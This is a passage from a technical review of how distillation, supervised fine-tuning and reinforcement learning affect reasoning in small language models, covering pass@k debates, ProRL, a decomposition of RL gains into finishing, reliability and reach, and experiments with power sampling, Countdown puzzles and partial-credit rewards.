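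The example also demonstrates the habit of checking. After deriving the formula, the text continues "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes back over the steps. As with Karpathy's double check, the check reveals no mistake. A solution that abandons a failed approach can also teach a model how to recover. Qu cites research that links checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal with improvement under RL.

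A factual answer shows much less procedure than a worked solution does. A model can't work out who sang a particular song if it hasn't already learned that fact. The 2023 and 2025 results therefore differ partly because DeepSeek used far more data and partly because the maths tests depend on procedures, which worked solutions can demonstrate.

### Small students learn less from long solutions

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models should always train on the longest solutions from the strongest teacher, as the success of DeepSeek's student might suggest. It used ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, all already post-trained. Each student trained for two passes on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. The first comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and short ones from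 an ordinary model of the same size. The second used teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores of eight of the students on five maths tests.

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
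| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short solutions, while every student with 7 billion or more learned better from long ones. Li and colleagues also put the threshold for learning better from a weaker teacher at about 3 billion parameters, but in their results the weaker teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the weaker teacher was the same model. Training on its own answers brought this student within 0.3 points of its score after training on answers from a teacher 24 times its size.

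The differences near the threshold are small. For Qwen2.5-3B, 1.3 of the 3.1 points in favour of short solutions come from AIME, where the two versions differ by two problems out of 30. The evidence is stronger at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The scores compare two trained versions of each student, so they don't measure how much either gained over its starting model.

Training on long solutions may hurt a small model partly because some of its answers never finish. Answers from the Qwen2.5-3B version trained on long solutions averaged 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 for the version trained on short ones. In one example from Li and colleagues, the version trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and never stopped. Scoring only the answers that ended properly would show how much of the gap between the two versions is due to worse reasoning.

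Their remedy is to mix one long solution with every four short ones. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's average to 45.9 and Llama-3.2-3B's to 35.1, higher than training on either kind alone achieved. Mixing the two teachers' answers in the same proportion worked about as well. They found the best proportion by comparing averages on the same five tests, which probably slightly overstates the mixture's benefit.

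These results may be compatible with DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's student had about a hundred times as many examples and started from a maths model. Li and colleagues also found that the gap was much smaller for a maths version of Qwen2.5-1.5B than for the general version, and they suspect that limited subject knowledge is the main reason small students do poorly.

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, got a similar result with a general model of 0.5 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved 24.7% of the MATH-500 problems on combinatorics and probability. After SFT on one long solution to each of about 32,000 problems, it solved 17.9%. After SFT on a similar number of solutions to only 4,700 problems, about six for each, it solved 23.2%. SFT therefore did less harm when the solutions covered fewer problems, but SFT alone didn't raise the score in either case.

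### SFT and RL on the same problems

DeepSeek's student and Kim and colleagues' RL model were trained on different problems as well as by different methods. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model with each method on the same maths problems. RL brought small gains in maths and did little harm elsewhere, whereas SFT brought larger gains in maths and larger losses elsewhere. SFT also changed the parameters more, particularly in the middle layers. The researchers suspected that these changes caused the losses on knowledge tests and tested this by freezing parts of the model, but the results were inconclusive. They claim in the title that SFT replaces old capabilities, but call the evidence preliminary in the abstract.

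The effect of SFT depends heavily on which model wrote the example answers. Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and used up to eight correct ones per problem for SFT. They then repeated the SFT with answers from the version they had trained by RL.

| Training | Training problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% |
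| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Training the model on its own answers helped mainly on problems it had already seen. Training it on the RL model's answers gave almost the whole benefit of RL, although the RL model was the same size and had started from the same parameters. Kim and colleagues infer that RL produced good answers that the model could not give before. RL may instead have made a rare kind of answer common, and picking eight correct answers from the starting model would mostly have missed that kind.

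*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) likewise found that a model scored 8 to 11 points higher after RL than after SFT on its own correct answers, with the same prompts. Repeating the cycle of sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones narrowed the gap on one set of prompts from 10.9 to 7.7 points. On unfamiliar problems, RL's lead was only about 3 points and could have been due to chance.

SFT can beat RL when the correct answers come from a source other than the model being trained. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to call software functions. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples, SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons, and on one dataset it raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 66.0% to 85.6%. On other datasets RL did better more often, but its average lead was less than one point. A correct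 function call is short and has only one form, so an example shows the model nearly everything it has to learn.

A single accuracy score can also hide uneven changes in individual skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) tested five reasoning skills in maths models. In its 4-billion-parameter model, SFT roughly tripled the score for finding errors but lowered the scores for listing cases and simulating a process. RL's effects were more even.

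### When a high SFT score misleads

The model that scores best after SFT does not always score best after RL, though many developers who run RL after SFT assume it will. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to check this assumption in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, training on more SFT examples raised the SFT score substantially but left the score after RL unchanged. Repeating the same examples for more passes also raised the SFT score but lowered the score after RL.

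A likely reason is that repetition makes a model's samples more alike, so RL has fewer problems with both right and wrong samples to learn from. Training on short examples had a similar effect in a 12-billion-parameter model. It raised the SFT score fastest but led to a lower final score than training on randomly chosen examples. Kang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out solutions and pass@k with a large k were better predictors of the final score.

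In *CoScale-RL*, the SFT model trained on several solutions per problem scored 23.2%, slightly below its starting model, but reached 40.7% once RL was added to the training. RL after SFT on single solutions reached only 16.7%. The two RL runs also differed in other ways, since the better one sampled more answers per problem where necessary and used a further round of SFT to combine the results of several runs. Even so, the SFT score alone gave no reason to expect the better result.

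Results on other tasks are mixed. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) found that RL worked best after 8 to 10 passes of SFT and added almost nothing after 12 or 14, even though the models trained for 12 or 14 passes had the best scores before RL. In *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which assigned billing codes to hospital cases, a stronger SFT model generally led to a better result after RL. A higher SFT score seems to be a useful guide to the result of RL when it comes from more varied examples, but a poor one when it comes from repeating the same examples.

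### How much the students already knew

The best evidence that distillation can add capability comes from repeated sampling. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student could solve more problems within 256 tries than its starting model. They also trained their own student only on a teacher's answers to problems the starting model could already solve. This student was right more often on the first try, but it did not solve a wider range of problems and did worse on the hardest ones.

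They conclude that distillation widens the range only when it brings new knowledge. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because leaving out the unsolved problems also removes any procedures that only those problems require, and DeepSeek's student also had far more examples. The result does show that imitating a stronger model's way of reasoning isn't enough by itself.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 samples per competition problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from DeepSeek's distilled model and from versions trained by RL, then grouped solutions with similar wording. The distilled model had more distinct correct solutions than the starting model, while RL reduced the number of distinct solutions, both correct and incorrect. They interpret the extra solutions as new strategies, but their measure is based on shared strings of characters,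 so it can count one method worded two ways as two. The models also came from different developers and had different training data, so the contrast can't be attributed to the training method alone.

Qwen2.5-Math had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so distillation may have taught it mainly to use what it knew. Some gains fit this explanation. In *GFT*, SFT raised the model's score on word problems with tables from 24.6% to 79.3%, but its score on AMC competition problems only from 30.2% to 31.3%. The model could already solve almost half of the MATH problems, so it hardly needed to learn arithmetic with tables. The poor results of small general models with long solutions also suggest that distillation relies on knowledge from pretraining.

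In Qu's terms, a base model may be able to factor an equation, reject a case and check a result, but never combine these steps on a hard problem. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens probably taught its student some procedures for combining such steps, since the student solved problems that its starting model failed in 256 tries. A stricter test would put a few long solutions in the starting model's prompt before sampling.

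Chess avoids the objection because some models play it very badly to begin with. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* used SFT and then RL to take a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from very poor play to better play than leading open reasoning models. Training on single best moves led to strong play, but after RL the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves led to comparable play with reasoning that did match, a difference that the score alone would not have revealed.

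## What reinforcement learning gains consist of in small reasoning models

Distillation let DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solve problems that its starting model had failed in 256 tries. Outcome RL also raises a model's score on a single try, but it seldom extends the range of problems the model can solve and often shrinks it. Yue and colleagues drew attention to this in 2025, and researchers have since argued about what the single-try gain consists of.

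### One try and a thousand tries

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL models did better with one try on maths benchmarks of every difficulty, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries. Even some RL models that led by nearly 30 points with one try fell behind with more tries.

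A single RL run can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is over 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva. After RL, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

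They also found that the problems an RL model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model gave a fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Each left the RL model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so much of the base model's ability remained to be elicited.

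Evidence from a small model points the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after RL. When sampled, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average and solved each at least once in 64 tries. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions, where the RL models had a clear lead up to 64 tries, but the lead shrank as the number of tries approached 256.

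### The case for longer training

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued the opposite in 2025 with ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL. They claimed that base models overtake RL models mainly in subjects that pretraining has covered well, and that RL can expand a model's abilities elsewhere. Their evidence included logic puzzles on which their starting model, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, did poorly. The second version of ProRL trained for 3,000 steps, more than six times as many as Minder's run, on 136,000 problems from maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following.

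*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions of ProRL with the starting model. Four of its eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The team drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the benchmark, and counted a question as solved if at least one was right. The table also includes a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, tested only on maths, with 256 answers per question.

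| RL model | Both models solve | Only the RL model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL version 2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries the starting model also solved every question, as the ProRL model did. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. The ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of tries on three puzzle tasks, including a larger graph-colouring task. So there is some support for Liu and colleagues' claim, particularly outside maths, which accounts for 39 of the 48 questions newly solved by the second version.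 But for each question the RL model gained, it failed on more than three that the starting model had solved.

A few of these questions would probably switch columns if Wu and colleagues repeated the sampling, because one right answer among thousands of samples is enough for a question to count as solved. That randomness affects both gains and losses, so it is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

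The losses may depend on how RL is done rather than on RL itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts become solvable, mostly early in training, while losses on other problems build up later. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on problems in a planned order raised pass@256 above the base model's on nearly every benchmark tested, whereas ordinary RL often did not.

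### Splitting the gain on a single try

Neither side of this dispute explains the rise in pass@1 itself, which most developers report. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides this rise into three parts, using a method that takes account of the token budget, the maximum length of a response. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before giving a final answer, and if they reach the limit first, they usually score zero.

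- **Finishing** is the gain from ending more answers within the budget.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often in the answers that do end.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems that the starting model finished in all eight tries and got wrong every time, minus what the starting model scores on problems that the RL model finished and got wrong in all eight.

Reach includes a subtraction to correct for chance. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so each model will seem to solve a few problems that the other can't.

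Suppose a model answers each of 100 test problems eight times. Before RL, it finishes every answer to 20 of the problems but gets them all wrong. It finishes half of its answers to the other 80, and 80% of the finished ones are right, so it scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32 points. After RL, it finishes 75% of its answers to those 80 problems, and 90% of the finished ones are right, which gives it 54 points. It also gets 10% of its answers to the 20 hard problems right, which adds 2 points and brings the total to 56.

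Finishing is the change in the finishing rate multiplied by the RL model's accuracy on finished answers:

80 × (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.90 = 18 points

Reliability starts from the change in accuracy on finished answers, multiplied by the starting model's finishing rate:

80 × 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 4 points

Suppose also that the starting model earns 1 point on problems that the RL model got wrong in all eight tries. Reach is then 2 − 1 = 1 point. The subtracted point is added to reliability, which becomes 5, so the parts still add up to the whole gain of 24 points (18 + 5 + 1).

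### What twenty models gained

Yang applied the split to twenty published RL models. Fifteen have between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, three have 7 billion, one has 14 billion and one has 32 billion. All had trained on competition maths, and Yang tested them on maths and physics. Among the recipes with published descriptions of their training data, all except ProRL used data with at most about 1% physics.

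At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the budget accounted for 82% of the change in score. This figure counts losses the same way as gains and excludes reach. The starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics answers at those budgets, so they could gain a lot from writing shorter answers. The reward encourages brevity because an unfinished answer usually earns nothing, however good its reasoning.

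A model might fail to finish because it doesn't know how to solve the problem. To test this, Yang selected problems on which the RL models finished more often and scored higher, then let the starting models write up to 64,000 tokens. The extra room made up for most of what RL had added. On the problems selected at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, compared with 68% for the RL models. On those selected at 8,000 tokens, it rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the RL models.

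The results differ when each model gets the budget it had in its own RL training. For sixteen of the twenty models, that budget was long enough for the starting model to finish at least 93% of its physics answers. Reliability rose in all sixteen, adding 3.2 points on average, while finishing more answers added only 0.2. The table shows the split on physics for six of the small models, in percentage points. The parts don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

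| RL model | Token budget | Answers finished, before and after RL | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 2 (1.5B) | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek (1.5B) | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath (1.5B) | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| KnowRL (1.5B) | 24,000 | 98% → 98% | +0.6 | +3.7 | 0.0 | +4.3 |
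| QuestA (1.5B) | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Polaris (1.7B) | 48,000 | 99% → 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

ProRL's reliability figure is negative because the problems the model newly finishes are harder than the rest and lower its average accuracy on finished answers, not because RL made its reasoning worse. When Yang compared accuracy only on problems that both models finished, ProRL's reliability rose by 2.3 points.

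QuestA and Polaris became more accurate, but they also wrote longer answers, which hit the token limit more often and cancelled part of the gain. On physics, both scored below their starting models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but not with the limits used in their own training. Yang therefore recommends comparing an RL model with its starting model at the RL model's training limit or higher.

### Problems only the RL model solved

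Reach averaged 0.3 points over the twenty models and never exceeded 2.1 on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. To check whether this small gain was real, Yang examined 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem and its starting model had given eight finished answers, all wrong.

In 121 of these cases, the budget was 16,000 tokens. The starting models solved 87 of them when given 56 more tries. In another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again. In 9 more, the answers differed only in form (0.000225 g and 0.225 mg, for example), which left 3. Yang read the other 23 cases without generating new answers, and 2 of those remained. In total, 5 of the 144 cases (3.5%) remained, two of them from ProRL.

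Yang also used a language model to look for new steps in the RL models' reasoning. It examined 40 problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of its eight tries and that the RL model had solved more often. For 12 of them, the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. The language model identified a decisive step in 26 of the other 28, and all of these steps also appeared in the starting model's answers.

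This is partly a result of how the problems were chosen, because the starting model had solved each one at least once and must usually have used the step to do so. Its wrong answers are more informative. They also contained the step, but in 17 of the 26 cases the model did not carry it through. The model seems to have had the procedure but not applied it reliably.

### How much the split can settle

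*What Outcome RL Buys* is a preprint by a single author, and a language model read most of the solutions. All the starting models were reasoning models, and most had learned from a stronger model's answers, so distillation had already widened the range of problems they could solve. RL may add more to an ordinary base model. The results also depend on a strict answer checker. A more lenient one reduced the reliability gain by about 8%.

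The main physics set includes only problems that an 8-billion-parameter model can solve at least sometimes, which limits how much reach the small models could show. On 671 physics problems without that filter, reach was still between −0.6 and 1.8 points. QuestA and KnowRL, which were trained on prompts that included partial solutions or hints, had the most reach there. In 19 cases, one of these two models was right in at least half of its tries and its starting model never was, and 13 of these cases held up when Yang checked them. RL with hints therefore seems to have added a few solutions, though Yang suspects that the training problems may matter more than the hints.

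Eight samples is a small number for deciding what a model can't do, as the 87 recovered cases show. But these errors affect both sides about equally, and the subtraction in reach allows for them. The RL models solved 23% and the starting models 27% when given 24 more tries at physics problems that the other model had got wrong in all eight. A bigger weakness is that Yang's definition leaves out problems where the starting model was never right and hit the token limit at least once. For ProRL at 8,000 tokens, these problems contribute more than a third of the gain, and counting them would raise its reach to 6.7 points.

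Yang treats these cases as a matter of behaviour, because the starting model's own answers nearly always contained the decisive step. But for ProRL and two other models with tight budgets, the starting model solved only 37 of 84 such cases when it could write 64,000 tokens. It is hard to say whether the other 47 are also a matter of behaviour. A model may know a step without knowing that it is the one to pursue, and if it abandons the right approach every time, it can't solve the problem in any useful sense.

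### Objections to pass@k

Yang's focus on one try avoids two common objections to Yue and colleagues' measure. One is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Besides the GSM8K solutions, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to seven hard problems from the AIME 2024 competition, which it had solved less than 5% of the time. One problem was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. For the RL model, four of six problems did. A few of the successes by both models were therefore probably guesses. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because the base models also overtook the RL models on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works.

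The other objection is that a user gets one answer. A model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 tries is useful only to someone who can tell it from the 999 wrong ones. That may be feasible for software with good tests, but it isn't for a homework question. Yue and colleagues accept this and offer pass@k as a measure of a model's limits, not its usefulness. RL can therefore make a model much more useful without extending those limits.

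It is also unclear how many tries a model should get before it counts as unable to solve a problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every text some probability, so it can in principle produce any solution. If RL raises a success rate from 0.1% to 50%, whether that counts as elicitation or a new capability depends on the threshold chosen. Most of the small models' gains are far from this borderline, though. In the graph-colouring task, for example, the starting model was right 12% of the time on its first try.

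### Getting part of the gain without training

If RL mostly makes existing solutions more probable, better prompting or sampling should recover some of the gain. Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating the untrained model correctly was enough to match the gains in several well-known RL papers. Format is one reason. In a longer run, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that putting the answer inside the required tags accounted for more of the improvement than better reasoning did. Under lenient scoring, which doesn't depend on the tags, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps, so the tags don't explain all of the gain.

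Karan and Du proposed a sampling method in 2025 that needs no training, and reported results close to those of RL on MATH-500. Their "power sampling" raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)⁴

If the base model makes one answer twice as probable as another, power sampling with an exponent of 4 makes it 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing probabilities.

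In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models they had trained with RL. The table shows accuracy on a single try.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Most probable token | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
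| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 18% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. On AIME, it was no better overall than always taking the most probable token. One problem was the limit of 8,192 tokens, under which the share of AIME answers that never reached a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A longer limit or a different base model might help, but in these tests RL did considerably more than make the base model's most likely answers more common.

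### A few decisive tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where RL had changed the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They generated text with the base model and, at each position, compared its most probable next token with the RL model's. When the two differed, they used the RL model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model as usual. The two differed at about 4% of positions.

On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on one try and the RL model solved 19.3%. The mixed version, with one token in 25 replaced, solved 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain. The replaced tokens affected everything that followed, and the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504.

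Every answer from the mixed version began with "Alright", as the RL model's answers usually did. Making the base model start with this word, with no other replacements, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The base model sometimes began by continuing the chat template, so some of this increase may have come from the opening word steering it into an answer. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most probable token at the same positions gave only 1.5 of those points.

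The base model can therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it doesn't choose the turning points well by itself. In one problem, its solution missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the version with tokens borrowed from the RL model checked for the overlap and got the right answer. The experiment doesn't show that the base model could already choose when to make this check, since that choice came from the RL model.

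The mixed version also kept more variety than the RL model. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model.

### Solutions lost at the first move

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed also seems to occur at particular points. Zhou and Li (2026) studied it in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 by starting with "4 ×" or "5 −". A program can list every solution to each puzzle, so they knew exactly which ones a model missed.

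The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained with outcome RL and, at several stages, answered each of 150 new puzzles 320 times. In the table, coverage is the average share of a puzzle's possible solutions that the model found.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

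After step 50, the model became more accurate and less varied, but at the end it was still better than the base model on all three measures. This differs from Yue and colleagues' result, but fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so its scores were a poor measure of its ability. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss of variety from step 50.

They then tested whether the late model could no longer complete the missing solutions or just rarely began them. Without help, the model completed a solution with a given rarely chosen opening 1.8% of the time. When they supplied the opening, in the form "Let me try: 4 ×", it succeeded 21.2% of the time. The model from step 50 succeeded 11.3% of the time with the same help. RL had made the model better at the arithmetic after these openings but less likely to choose them.

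RL can reduce the variety of a model's answers because it learns only from the answers the model samples. If one way of opening an answer does slightly worse than the others at first, it becomes less probable, so the model tries it less often and has fewer chances to improve on it. Some of the variety can be restored afterwards. When Zhou and Li blended the late model's weights in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50, coverage rose by 37% without any loss in pass@1.

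So a fall in pass@k after RL is poor evidence that a model has lost an ability, at least in puzzles this short. Zhou and Li found that on longer maths problems, the choice of opening was still the main obstacle, but failures in later steps became a second one.

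## Whether reinforcement learning can teach what a model never produces

The Countdown model in the previous section still sometimes wrote its neglected openings, so RL could have rewarded them. When a model never gives a right answer, outcome RL has nothing to reward. Researchers have tested this limit by changing how often a model gives a particular answer before RL begins. They have also tried to overcome it with partial credit, worked examples and tasks that combine simpler skills.

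### When every sample fails

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues derive the limit from GRPO's update rule. As in Minder's run, the update weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, but GRPO also divides this difference by the spread of the rewards. The weight of answer i, called its "advantage", is

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + ε)

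Here r_i is the answer's reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With G answers, the update from the problem is

A_1 · g_1 + A_2 · g_2 + … + A_G · g_G

where g_i is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make answer i more probable.

If every answer is wrong, each advantage is 0, and so is the sum. An answer with one mistake in its last line then gets no more credit than gibberish.

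A problem can therefore guide training only if its samples include both right and wrong answers. For a model that solves it with probability p, the chance of such a mixture is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight samples, this is 99% when p is 50%, 25% when p is 3.5%, and 4% when p is 0.5%. The calculation treats each problem separately, but in a normal run, practice on easier problems can raise p on a problem the model has always failed. This is how Qu's small Gemma model could start from a handful of solved prompts.

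### A planted sentence

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues controlled p directly. The task was to produce a film quote about life being like a box of chocolates. They used three versions of each of four Qwen models: the unmodified model, one primed by SFT on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were the quote, and one trained to avoid the quote.

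They then ran RL with one of two rewards. The all-or-nothing reward was zero unless the output contained the exact quote, with a deduction for extra text. The partial-credit reward was

1 − D / n

where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quote, and n is the length of the longer text. An output that stops ten characters before the end of the 68-character quote gets 1 − 10/68 = 0.85. The table shows how often the models produced the quote.

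| Model | Before RL | After all-or-nothing RL | After partial-credit RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, primed | 7.96% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, primed | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |

The versions trained to avoid the quote stayed at zero with both rewards. With the all-or-nothing reward, the unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although their measurements show a rise from 0.48% to 10.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the quote only after priming, with either reward.

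Among the three smallest models, learning improved with size, but the largest model learned nothing without priming. How often a model produced the quote before RL evidently mattered more than its size. Size may still matter indirectly, because priming raised the rate of producing the quote to only 8% in the smallest model but to 43% in the largest. A small model may need more priming examples before RL can work.

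Clay and colleagues conclude that a good partial-credit reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never produces. Their results support this for Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about one success in 200, but not for Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quote in 10,000 samples and still didn't after RL. The partial-credit reward can rank wrong answers, but perhaps Qwen3-8B's outputs were all so far from the quote that the differences between them gave no useful direction.

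### Partial credit on a maths problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one AIME problem and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

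To assign partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five steps. Setting up the factorisation earned 0.05 and later steps more, up to 0.25 for removing the pair counted twice. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 and the right answer earned 1. Before RL, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of samples. The all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, and partial credit raised it to 92.2%.

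This is a large gain in reliability, but a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time already has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 tries. By this report's definition, RL elicited the solution. The list of steps also gave the training an outline of the solution, which the researchers had to know in advance. Because they trained and tested on the same problem, the result can't show whether the model learned a method it could use on others.

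The all-or-nothing reward did much worse here than on the film quote, although both 7-billion-parameter models started with a success rate of nearly 4%. There is evidently no single starting success rate above which RL works. The results probably differ because every successful quote reinforces the same few words, while successful solutions to a maths problem can vary.

The version trained to avoid the right answer, 117, never gave it, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is what it would earn by answering 118 every time. It may have relearned most of the solution while still avoiding 117.

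### Checking and backtracking

What a model can learn from RL also depends on how it works through a problem. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter base models the same RL training on Countdown. Both scored low at first, but after 250 steps Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

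Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' answers:

- checking a result
- backtracking from a failed attempt
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama rarely showed these habits at any stage.

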